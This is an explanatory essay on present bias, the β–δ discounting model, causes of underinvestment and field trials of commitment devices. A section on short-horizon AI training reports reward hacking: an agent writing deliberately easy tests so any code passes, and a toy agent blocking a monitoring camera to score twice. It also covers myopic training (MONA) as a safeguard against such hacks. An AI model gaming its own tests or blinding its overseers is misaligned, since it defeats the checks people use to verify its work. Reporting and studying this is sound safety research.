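# Present bias, commitment devices and paying people to invest, as an analogy for short-horizon AI

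## What are present bias and AI myopia?

Present bias is the extra weight people give to costs and benefits that arrive now, beyond any steady preference for sooner over later. It is one of economists' main explanations for why people who intend to study, exercise or save keep putting it off. An AI system is myopic if its developers build or train it so that only immediate reward, or reward within a short window, shapes its behaviour. Both present bias and AI myopia can prevent investment, which here means giving something up now for a later benefit. Examples include studying, testing a program before release and writing documentation for whoever has to maintain it.

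*Time's Influence* (Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei, 2026) draws on 78 empirical studies of present bias in people, which link it to credit-card borrowing, overspending, poor diet and missed medical screening. In a French study, smokers with present bias quit later in life and after more failed attempts. Present bias also affected whether people kept exercising, but had no significant effect on whether they started. Much of this evidence is correlational, so the behaviour may have other explanations.

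### Steady discounting and the β–δ model

For much of the twentieth century, economists described choices over time with exponential discounting, which Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson developed in 1928 and 1937. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a cost or benefit by the same factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a benefit worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes one period later and 81 if it comes two periods later. Someone who discounts this way may be very impatient, but the passage of time alone never changes their plans, because Wednesday counts for δ times as much as Tuesday whether they are choosing on Tuesday morning or a year ahead.

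A constant daily discount factor cannot describe real impatience. People are impatient over days but fairly patient over years, and any impatience large enough to notice over a day compounds into an absurd amount over a year. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) gives the example of Johnny, who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If he discounts steadily, his factor for a whole year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 0.026. He would then care about forty times as much about this moment as about the same moment next year, which nobody does.

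The β–δ model handles this with a second factor, β (beta). Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, write it as:

Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

Uₜ is the total value of a course of action as the person sees it in period t. Lowercase uₜ is the pleasure or pain felt in period t, uₜ₊₁ is that of the next period, and so on. δ applies once for each period of delay, as before, while β applies once to everything after the present, however distant. Both factors are above 0 and at most 1. When β equals 1, the formula reduces to steady discounting, and when β is below 1, the person has present bias. Typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1, so value drops sharply between now and the next period and very little with each period after that.

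The quantities in the formula are experiences, which economists call utility, not payments. A person with savings or credit can spend money at a different time from when they receive it, so a choice between a payment today and a payment next month reveals little about present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite an experiment in which Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger tested for present bias with both money and unpleasant work, and found it only for the work.

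Whether an activity counts as an investment depends on the person. For most people, exercise is unpleasant now and healthy later. Ericson and Laibson point out that a present-bias model predicts too much exercise for the rare person who loves the sensation, for the same reason it predicts that others watch too much television.

### An effort of 10 and a return of 15

Suppose an effort costs 10 units of utility now and returns 15 the next day. Let δ be 1, so that there is no steady discounting, and let β be 0.5. Today the return counts for only 7.5, so the net value of investing is −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, and the person refuses. If the person invests tomorrow instead, both the cost and the return lie in the future, so β halves both, and the net value seen from today is −5 + 7.5 = 2.5. The person therefore plans to invest tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so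 the net value is −2.5 again and the person refuses. The same thing happens every day, so the person keeps planning to invest but never does.

The table sets this person beside three others who face the same choice.

| Who is choosing | Value today of investing today | Value today of investing tomorrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting (β = 1, δ = 1) | −10 + 15 = 5 | −10 + 15 = 5 | Invests |
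| Present bias (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | −10 + 7.5 = −2.5 | −5 + 7.5 = 2.5 | Refuses, plans to invest, refuses again |
| Steady discounting (β = 1, δ = 0.6) | −10 + 9 = −1 | −6 + 5.4 = −0.6 | Refuses and plans to refuse |
| Counts only the present | −10 | 0 | Refuses and never plans to invest |

The present-biased person and the steady discounter both refuse today, so an observer needs to know their plans to tell them apart. Economists who want to measure β therefore need to see the same people make two kinds of choice, some between now and later and others between two later dates.

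The reversal happens only within a certain range of costs. With a return of 15 and β at 0.5, the person immediately does anything that costs less than 7.5 and never plans to do anything that costs more than 15. If the cost is between 7.5 and 15, the person always intends to do it tomorrow.

Whether the refusal is a mistake depends on the standard. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue for judging a person's welfare with β set to 1, which is how the person judges the choice well in advance. By that standard, the present-biased person loses 5 each time he refuses. The steady discounter loses nothing by his own standard, because he judges the effort the same way on every date. Paying him to make the effort may benefit his employer or his children, but it doesn't correct a mistake on his part.

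Ericson and Laibson are wary of the word "bias" for a related reason, and prefer the term "present-focused preferences", because people can favour the present without making a mistake. For instance, someone who is unsure how likely a promised reward is to fall through may sensibly discount the near future steeply and the far future less. This person would not be failing at self-control and would have no use for a commitment device.

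### Naive and sophisticated people

Present-biased people can be naive or sophisticated about their bias. Naive people don't realize they will still be biased tomorrow. In the example, they expect each day to invest the next day, are wrong every time, and see no point in committing to a plan they already expect to keep. Sophisticated people know that when tomorrow comes, they will value investing at −2.5.

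Even with that knowledge, the sophisticated person refuses today, correctly predicts another refusal tomorrow, and never invests. But the knowledge does give them a reason to want a commitment device, an arrangement that a person enters voluntarily and that limits later choices or penalizes backing out. Seen from today, investing tomorrow is worth 2.5, so the sophisticated person would give up as much as 2.5 to secure it. A penalty of more than 2.5, felt at the moment of refusing, would be enough to make them invest tomorrow.

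Partly naive people fall between the two, because they know they have some present bias but underestimate it. In the example, they can end up waiting just as the naive person does. Someone whose true β is 0.5 but who expects it to be 0.8 tomorrow calculates that tomorrow's sum will be −10 + 12 = 2, and waits, confident of acting then. Any expected β above two thirds produces the same false forecast. A person can therefore admit to being a procrastinator and still see no need for a deadline.

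O'Donoghue and Rabin think that models with some naivety describe behaviour better than models without it. They cite people who predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet or quit smoking tomorrow. They add that the exact degree of naivety has proved hard to measure.

The model developed over about forty years. In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz studied preferences that change with the passage of time and distinguished people who foresee the change from people who do not. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the β–δ formula in 1968 to study generations, with uₜ₊₁ as the welfare of the next generation and β measuring how much less the living care about everyone who comes after them. Meanwhile, psychologists studying animals had proposed hyperbolic discounting, a smooth curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. David Laibson applied the β–δ formula to a single person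 over time in his 1994 dissertation and a 1997 article, which brought present bias into mainstream economics. From 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin worked out what follows when the person is naive, meaning they do not foresee the change in their preferences.

### Short horizons in AI systems

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by trial and error. The system, which researchers call an agent, takes actions and receives numerical rewards, and the training procedure adjusts it so that it collects more reward. The quantity to maximize is usually the return, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes in a form that amounts to:

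Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t onward, each r is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Like δ in the economists' formula, γ is applied once more for each further step of delay. The standard formula has no equivalent of β, the present-bias term. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent therefore discounts at a steady rate, and its discounting cannot produce the reversal in the 10-and-15 example. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) observes that the measured preferences of people and animals, by contrast, do not fit a single steady factor.

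The value of γ determines how far ahead rewards still matter. At 0.99 the weights on all rewards add up to 100, so the agent in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. At 0.9 they add up to 10, and at 0 only the next reward has any weight. A γ of 0.99 is a common default, and it is the same discounting that made Johnny an impossible person. A reward 365 steps away keeps only 2.6 percent of its value. This is not odd in software, because γ does not describe anyone's preferences.

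Economists treat the discount factor as a trait of a person that they can estimate from choices. In reinforcement learning, Rawat notes, it is often a "user-chosen tuning parameter", and programmers frequently choose it for reasons that have little to do with how much the future matters. A discount factor (γ) below 1 keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and helps the calculation settle on an answer. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a general finding that training with neural networks is markedly more stable with γ below 1, even on tasks whose stated goal involves no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) warns that too low a γ makes behaviour myopic, while a γ of exactly 1 can make learning unstable. A designer can quickly change γ, which no one can do with a person's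 β.

Myopic optimization is the extreme case. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as training in which each action is optimized only for its own immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ to 0. A short-horizon or myopic AI system is one whose training or design gives weight only to reward that arrives at once or within a few steps. Suppose writing thorough tests gives an agent a reward of −10 now and 15 at the next step. Writing them now raises the return only if γ is above two thirds. At γ = 0, writing them now scores −10 and planning to write them later scores 0, as in the last row of the table.

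The definition concerns what training rewards, and an agent's behaviour can have a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs. An agent with myopic training may likewise act in ways that bring benefits much later, but training does not push it to find such actions because of those later benefits.

### Why a designer would choose a short horizon

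Myopic training is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designer would reject on understanding it. Some hacks take a single step, such as a chatbot's flattering answer. In others, an early action earns little by itself but sets up a later gain. In one DeepMind experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, so that almost any code would pass. The reward for an easy test comes at the later step, so training each action only on its own reward doesn't reinforce writing easy tests.

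The effect can be large in small experiments. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzes data that DeepMind released from a toy world in which an agent moves boxes under a camera and can cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 percent of runs, and DeepMind's method led to none. That method combines a short horizon with an overseer's ratings of each action, so the result can't be attributed to the short horizon alone.

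In brain imaging, agents can be trained to trace nerve fibres through scans. An agent that earns reward for every step may loop around inside the white matter instead of finishing the path. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) reports that a search for good settings mostly picked values of the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.85, well below the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The paper suggests that a lower γ may discourage looping, but it did not isolate this effect.

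Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon does not prevent single-step hacks, and that an agent trained this way will miss good strategies that no human overseer could have foreseen. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose dangers they judged to be limited. A short horizon also discourages investment. An agent might write a deliberately easy test to make its next step trivial, or a careful test to catch a real bug. Both take effort now and bring reward only later, so setting γ to 0 removes the credit for both.

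Current technology doesn't force this choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put that length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. By May, when METR added a still stronger model, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long.

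METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Drawing on this update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

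These "time horizons" measure task difficulty, not the discount factor γ. They are still relevant because METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem. An agent that completes a week of such work takes many steps whose benefits come only later. A developer who deploys a short-horizon system in 2026 has chosen the short horizon, usually for safety or stable training.

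That choice leaves the developer asking whether an outside reward can make a system invest when it won't do so unprompted. In the 10-and-15 example, a reward given at the moment of effort would have to exceed 1 for the steady discounter, 2.5 for the present-biased person, and 10, the entire cost, for a system with γ at 0. For that system, a reward promised for any later step adds no incentive. Whoever provides the reward also has to judge that the work is worth 15, because the system's own objective doesn't include the later gain.

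## Do people underinvest because of present bias, or because they lack money or information?

An investment that costs 10 and returns 15 makes sense only for someone who has the 10, knows about the 15 and can count on receiving it. Many people who invest too little in schooling, farming or health lack the money, the information or the certainty. Economists weigh present bias against four other explanations: people can't borrow enough, face risks they can't insure against, have mistaken beliefs about the return, or have no safe place to save.

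The explanations predict different responses to an offer of help.

| Explanation | Why the person doesn't invest | What should help | What should help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The cost comes now and the return later | A reward at the moment of effort, or commitment if the person foresees the problem | Facts the person already knows |
| Borrowing limits | There is no cash and no lender | A loan or grant | Information, commitment |
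| Uninsured risk | A bad year would be ruinous | Insurance | A loan that falls due in bad years too |
| Wrong beliefs | The expected return is too small | Accurate information | Credit, insurance |
| Nowhere safe to save | Money disappears before it adds up | A secure box or account | Information |

In practice the predictions overlap. A loan moves the cost into the future, so it also appeals to a present-biased person with plenty of cash. With β at 0.5, postponing the payment of 10 until the return of 15 arrives raises the value of investing from −2.5 to 2.5. Learning that the return is higher can also lead a person to invest while still present-biased. If the return turns out to be 25, it counts for 12.5 today, which exceeds the cost of 10. The success of one offer therefore doesn't show why people were underinvesting, and researchers need either several offers or a direct measure of present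 bias.

### Measuring present bias with work instead of money

Most early experiments measured present bias with money. A researcher might ask what sum today is as good as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month is as good as $50 in two months. Someone who answers $40 to the first question and $45 to the second looks present-biased, because they would give up $10 to avoid a month's wait that starts now but only $5 to avoid one that starts in a month.

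When people choose between money now and money later, their choices may reflect only the interest rate they face, because they can save and borrow. Ericson and Laibson trace this point to Ramsey. These choices can also make people look more present-biased than they are. Participants who doubt that the researcher will pay next month, or whose rent is due, sensibly take the cash today.

People can't borrow or save an hour of tedious work the way they can money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for a seven-week experiment, reported in *Working Over Time* (2013, published in a journal in 2015). Participants copied rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished the study received $100 in week 7, so their choices affected only when they worked.

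In week 1, participants used sliders to divide tasks between weeks 2 and 3. The exchange rate varied, so each extra task in week 2 removed between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks from week 3. In week 2, when that week's tasks were due immediately, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. Participants then had to carry out one of their 20 decisions, chosen at random. Every week, before choosing, everyone also did ten tasks of each kind, so they had the same recent experience of the work each time and could not skip a week.

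The analysis covers the 80 people who finished and whose answers varied enough to estimate. On average they assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing a week ahead, and 24.1 when week 2 arrived. That difference gives a β of 0.888 for effort, with almost no steady discounting. The same people also divided money between dates, and any same-day payment was made in cash at the laboratory. Their β for money was 0.974 across all delays and 0.988 for choices with a three-week delay, which the researchers could not distinguish from 1.

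Even for effort, only 56 percent of participants were present-biased by the researchers' cutoff, while 29 percent had the opposite tendency and took on more work when the day came. Participants' β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for effort (−0.05), so a questionnaire about cash would have been a poor way to find the procrastinators in this group.

A participant might also have cut back for an ordinary reason, such as a busier week than expected. But the people who cut back most were more likely, later in the study, to choose to make their earlier decisions binding. Busy weeks would not explain that. Nearly all of them wanted the binding option only if it was free.

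A β of 0.888 implies much milder present bias than the 0.5 in the example, and its effect depends on whether the person can postpone. If the chance to invest comes only once, someone with this β makes an effort of 10 for any return above about 11.3, so they accept the return of 15. If they can wait a day without any penalty, investing today is worth −10 + 13.3 = 3.3, while investing tomorrow is worth 0.888 × 5 = 4.4. A naive person therefore postpones until tomorrow, then postpones again the next day. Mild present bias can explain why people keep putting off a valuable task, but it cannot easily explain why they turn down a large return offered only once.

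### How strong is present bias on average?

The Berkeley figure may understate present bias. The participants had volunteered to wait seven weeks for $100, which suggests they were unusually patient. The random draw may also have weakened the temptation, since each choice had only a small chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) tested whether certainty matters by asking workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was about to start. He found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to count.

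Timing affects the results for money too. *How Soon is Now?*, a laboratory experiment in Kenya, paid 494 people through the mobile-payment system M-Pesa. Estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924 when the payment came straight after the session, but the present bias disappeared when it came at the close of the same business day. Students at Berkeley showed little present bias even when paid cash on the spot, perhaps because they had savings or credit to fall back on.

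Because the results vary this much, a meta-analysis is a better guide than any single experiment. It has to correct for selective reporting, because researchers who find the expected bias are more likely to write it up. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and, after this correction, estimated β for money at 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For rewards other than money, β was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. Present bias over effort was stronger than over money but weaker than over other rewards, such as things people consume.

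The corrected estimate of β for money has moved towards 1 as evidence has accumulated. It was 0.87 in a 2021 version of the analysis, which covered 62 papers. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, are more cautious about the gap between money and other rewards. They gathered 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the slider design, and the gap narrowed once they corrected for modest over-reporting. The broader analysis deserves more weight on this point because their data come from a single method. Both analyses find that people are present-biased on average, and neither supports a typical β as low as 0.5.

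A workplace study suggests that present bias and a lack of credit can act together. Schilbach (2020), in the lecture course *Psychology and Economics*, describes a 13-month study by Kaur and colleagues of full-time data-entry workers in India. The workers earned a fixed amount for each accurate entry, and the researchers randomly assigned their weekly payday to Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. Output rose as payday approached. Someone who discounted the future at a steady rate would value pay six days away almost as much as pay one day away, so the pattern points to present bias. But it also requires that workers cannot easily borrow or draw on savings, because otherwise the date of payday would have little effect on when they could spend.

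### Telling boys what school is worth

In the Dominican Republic around 2001, at least 80 percent of young people finished primary school, but only 25 to 30 percent finished secondary. In *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, Jensen (2010) asked whether boys knew how much more they would earn by finishing secondary school. He surveyed households and found that men in their thirties with only secondary schooling earned 4,479 pesos a month on average, against 3,180 for men with only primary schooling, a difference of about 1,300 pesos (then roughly $78), or 41 percent.

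He then interviewed 2,250 boys in the eighth grade, the last compulsory year. On average, they expected secondary school to raise their monthly earnings by 329 pesos, about a quarter of the measured gap. About 42 percent expected no gain at all. Most said they knew about earnings mainly from people in their community, and a boy in a poor neighbourhood may know few adults who finished school.

Given these beliefs, even a boy with no present bias would have chosen to leave school. Jensen calculated from the boys' own figures, using an ordinary discount rate of 5 percent a year, that lifetime earnings would be worth 11 percent more without secondary school than with it, even if school were free.

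At a randomly selected half of the schools, interviewers ended the survey by reading out the measured earnings. Four to six months later, the earnings gap these boys expected had grown by 366 pesos more than it had among boys at the other schools. Over the next four years, they completed an average of 0.20 more years of schooling than the other boys. The share returning to school the next year was about four percentage points higher, which was borderline statistically significant. The share finishing secondary school was about two points higher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

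Boys from households above the median income gained 0.33 years of schooling, while boys from poorer households gained 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both groups had raised their expectations by similar amounts. Mistaken beliefs were evidently a large part of the problem for the better-off boys. The poorer boys learned the same facts and still left school, so something else was keeping them from staying. Jensen suspects poverty combined with no access to credit, but he did not design the trial to compare income groups, and poverty brings other disadvantages, including weaker schools.

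Present bias could have played a part too. The new information raised the earnings boys expected with secondary schooling by only about 80 pesos relative to the comparison group, and lowered those they expected without it by about 280. It therefore reduced the wages they thought they would lose by staying in school, a cost that comes much sooner than the benefit. Jensen notes that this probably made the message more effective than one that only raised expected earnings in the distant future.

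Better information also has a limited effect. In Jensen's data, a 1,000-peso rise in a boy's expected gain, enough to match the measured gain, was associated with a rise of nine percentage points in his chance of finishing secondary school, while about 70 percent of boys did not finish. A larger trial has since tested a cheaper way to inform students. *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes how researchers assigned 600 public schools with 43,000 students to three groups in 2015. One group saw videos on the general benefits of education, another saw the same videos with wage statistics added, and the comparison group saw nothing. Preliminary results suggest that the videos reduced dropout among eighth-graders.

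### Cash, insurance and a metal box

The effects of borrowing limits and risk are hard to separate by observation, because poor people usually face both. Karlan, Osei, Osei-Akoto and Udry (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, separated them with an experiment in northern Ghana that randomly gave some farmers cash, some insurance against bad rainfall and some both. The insurance paid out according to measured rainfall, so a farmer could not collect more by neglecting the crop.

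Insured farmers spent more on their farms and planted riskier crops with higher expected profits. They found the money themselves, which suggests that fear of a failed harvest had held them back more than a lack of cash. Present bias doesn't explain the result well either, because insured farmers still had to pay for planting up front. A lack of trust still limited the effect of insurance. When the price equalled the expected payout, 40 to 50 percent of farmers bought it, and demand rose among those who had received a payout or knew someone who had.

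In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, Dupas and Robinson (2013) gave members of local savings groups in Kenya ways to set aside money for health products such as mosquito nets. The simplest was a locked metal box, and the saver kept the key. Having the box raised health savings by 66 percent. The box did not bind savers, who could open it whenever they liked, so its success suggests that many had mainly needed a safe place for their money. It may also have helped with self-control, because taking money out of a locked box requires a deliberate act. Reserving the money strictly for health helped further only when the money was for emergencies, or when friends and relatives often asked the saver for money.

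Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies by Low-Income Households*, offered an efficient charcoal stove to about 1,000 households in Nairobi. The stove cut spending on charcoal by 39 percent and saved a household about $237 over two years, but households were willing to pay only $12 for it on average. A loan more than doubled the amount they were willing to pay, while drawing their attention to the savings did not raise it.

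A loan also appeals to a present-biased buyer, so the loan result alone cannot show that households lacked credit. The gap between the $12 offer and the $237 of future savings is better evidence. With β at 0.750, the pooled estimate for rewards other than money, a buyer would still value those savings at about $178. Present bias of ordinary strength therefore cannot account for an offer of $12, but a household that has little cash and cannot borrow might offer no more than that. Even the doubled offer was far below $237, so there may be other causes, such as a loan too short to spread the cost over the life of the stove.

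### Why the diagnosis matters

A payer who assumes present bias will choose a reward of the wrong size or kind if the cause is something else. Take again the effort that costs 10 and returns 15. Someone with β = 0.5 who knows the return values it at 7.5 when deciding, so a reward just above 2.5 at the moment of effort is enough. Now suppose the person has no present bias but believes, like the Dominican boys, that the return is only a quarter of its true size. They expect 3.75, so the reward has to exceed 6.25. The payer would have to offer it for every new effort until the person learned the true return, though simply telling them might have worked.

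A household that lacks cash rather than patience cannot buy a $40 stove on the promise of a bonus next month, however large the bonus is. The same money paid in advance would solve the problem, but it would work by supplying cash, as a grant or loan does. A fine for missing a savings target is worse, because it takes money from someone who never had enough to save. Paying an uninsured farmer to plant a riskier crop may push him into a gamble that he had good reason to refuse.

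Some people want to invest and can afford to, but don't know how. Paying students for higher test scores does little for those who have no idea how to raise them.

When people underinvest for several reasons, removing one may achieve nothing until the payer deals with the next. Information alone had no measurable effect on the poorer Dominican boys, but a scholarship alone might also have failed if they still believed that school brought no gain. In the Ghanaian study, some farmers received both kinds of help, so researchers can see whether the combination does more than either kind alone.

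Asking people about their plans is an easier first check. A naive present-biased person intends to invest and then doesn't, while someone who thinks the return is too small never intends to. In the later Dominican trial, more than 80 percent of the students said they planned to go to college, although only about half of Dominican students who finish eighth grade reach the end of secondary school. Present bias would produce that gap, but so would families running out of money.

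## Do commitment devices and deadlines work?

Commitment devices help some of the people who sign up for them, but most people decline them, and in several trials most of those who accepted broke the agreement and lost money. Economists have tested locked savings accounts, deposits that smokers forfeit if they keep smoking, pay contracts that penalize workers for a slow day, and deadlines that students set for themselves.

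### Why would anyone pay to have fewer options?

A steady discounter never pays to remove an option, because he can ignore the ones he doesn't want. A sophisticated present-biased person may want a penalty like the one in the 10-and-15 example. If the penalty is large enough to make her invest, she never has to pay it. A naive person won't bother with a penalty that takes money or trouble to arrange.

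*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device by its purpose. An opera season ticket is one if a woman buys it to make herself go, but not if she buys it to keep her husband from a football game. The paper calls a device hard if breaking the commitment carries a real penalty, such as forfeited interest, and soft if the penalty is only psychological, as when someone dips into a savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation".

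They also explain how a voluntary contract can do harm. In their example, a runner called Rachel promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. The contract helps her only if $1,000 is enough to keep her running and the run is worth the pain. She may be wrong about either when she signs. If she has forgotten how much the last miles hurt, she is better informed when she wants to walk than she was when she signed.

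Partly naive people may know they need a penalty but choose one that is too small. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) models this formally. In the 10-and-15 example, suppose a woman's true β is 0.5 but she expects it to be 0.6 tomorrow. She predicts that investing will then be worth −10 + 9 = −1, so she signs a contract with a penalty of 1.1 for refusing. The next day, investing is worth −2.5, so she refuses and pays the 1.1, which she would not have owed without the contract.

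Someone choosing the penalty for her own commitment device picks the smallest one she thinks will work, because she might fall ill or lose her income and have to pay it anyway. If she underestimates her present bias even slightly, the penalty will be too small to work.

In this model, awareness of their own bias can also put people off signing up. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that something outside a person's control will stop her from investing. If her β is 0.1 and she knows it, she knows she needs a penalty of 8.5 to make herself invest. She expects to lose 0.4 × 8.5 = 3.4 in penalties and gain 0.6 × 5 = 3 from investing, so she declines. Someone equally biased who believes her β is 0.6 thinks a penalty of about 1 is enough, so she signs up and then fails to invest.

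### Locked savings accounts in the Philippines

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, ran a trial with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients and randomly divided them into three groups. About half were to be offered a new account that paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one but allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount they had chosen. A marketer visited about a quarter to encourage them to save, without offering the account, and the rest were not contacted.

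Marketers offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. Most also bought a locked box for small change. The bank kept the key, whereas the owner of a Kenyan savings box could open it at will. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account, though the difference was only borderline significant. The link was weak for men.

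After a year, clients in the offer group had increased their savings at the bank by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those who heard nothing. That was 81 percent of what they had held before, but only borderline significant. Their average gain over clients who received only the marketing visit could have been due to chance. But they were 6 percentage points more likely than those clients to have raised their savings by at least a fifth, a significant difference. So the lock seems to have added something to the effect of the encouragement, though it is hard to tell how much.

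A minority of clients produced the gain. Half of the accounts never received a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within the year.

When the researchers checked the bank's records again after 32 months, the gain had shrunk to 33 percent and was no longer statistically significant (*Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts*, 2006). Even clients who had used the account heavily did not use it again for a new goal. The researchers suggest that the bank might have needed to keep prompting people. Married women in the offer group also gained more say in household decisions, and one client reported frequent fights with her husband over money she couldn't withdraw. Some women may have wanted the lock to protect their savings from relatives, so opening an account doesn't prove that a person knows she is present-biased.

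### Smokers who put down a deposit

The same bank later worked with Giné, Karlan and Zinman on *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Its marketers enrolled 2,000 smokers in the street, gave them all a leaflet about quitting, and offered 781 of them an account that paid no interest. A smoker who accepted put in at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add more over six months, usually through a collector who visited every week. The smoker then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the other deposits to charity.

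Eighty-three people, or 11 percent, signed up. About 12 percent accepted when a collector would come to them, compared with 4 percent when they had to go to the bank. By the end, the average balance was around 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

Two thirds of those who signed failed the test and lost their deposits, but the offer still seems to have helped. At a surprise test a year later, with no money at stake, people who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who got only the leaflet. The range depends on what the researchers assume about smokers they couldn't test. Between 9 and 15 percent of the leaflet group passed, so the relative gain was more than a third.

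The contract probably doesn't explain the entire gain. In the largest wave of the trial, 49 of 515 smokers signed it. If everyone who missed the one-year test was still smoking, about 59 of the 515 had quit, compared with about 44 expected at the leaflet group's rate. Only about 9 of those 59 had signed, fewer than the 15 extra quitters. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about the offer may have made quitting seem more achievable, though chance could also account for some of the difference. Of the three researchers, Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

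### Workers who chose to risk half their pay

The Indian data-entry workers whose output rose towards payday also took part in a test of commitment. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, paid them 0.03 rupees for each accurate entry. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it, but only half that rate on everything they had entered that day if they missed it. A target could therefore only lower a worker's pay, and anyone could avoid that risk by setting it at zero.

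Workers set a target above zero 36 percent of the time. Having the option to set a target raised output by 2.3 percent on average, according to Schilbach. Among workers who set one, the gain was about 6 percent, roughly what an 18 percent rise in the rate of pay would have produced. John reports that they met their targets 97 percent of the time, and attributes this to the large penalty for missing them and the workers' cautious choice of targets.

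Workers whose output rose most towards payday were 49 percent more likely to choose a target, and having the choice raised their output by 9 percent. This is the best evidence in any of these trials that people wanted a penalty because of present bias, since the same workers showed two separate signs of it. The connection strengthened with practice. Many workers experimented with targets early on, but after two months, those with a strong payday pattern were 20 percentage points more likely to choose one than those with a weak pattern.

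Present bias should make a penalty for missing a target more attractive the evening before than on the morning of the work, but workers chose targets about equally often at both times. Kaur and colleagues think that uncertainty about the next day, such as whether the network would be slow or the commute long, may have discouraged workers from choosing targets in the evening.

These contracts had an advantage over the savings and smoking contracts because each covered a single day. A worker who set a bad target lost half of one day's pay and could choose a different one next time. A smoker learned only after six months that the deposit had been too small to make him quit.

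### Do self-set deadlines help?

The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from two studies that Ariely and Wertenbroch published in 2002. In one, executives taking a course at MIT had to write three papers. Students in one section chose their own deadlines, with a grade penalty of 1 percent for each day late. They could have chosen the last day of term for all three papers and lost nothing, but about two thirds set earlier dates. Students in the other section, which had evenly spaced deadlines, earned slightly higher grades, 88.7 against 85.7. As Schilbach points out, the researchers did not assign students to sections at random, so one section may have had a better teaching assistant.

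The other study avoided that problem. Sixty people proofread texts over 21 days. Those given evenly spaced deadlines did best, those who chose their own came next, and those with only a final deadline did worst. This ranking is consistent with people being partly naive, meaning that they know they need deadlines but don't set them well. For two decades the study was a standard example of commitment devices working.

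The result did not replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study and found that changing the deadlines made a negligible difference to performance. Evenly spaced deadlines were no more effective than the others. The journal version, published in July 2026, describes the participants as adults enrolled at a large American public university.

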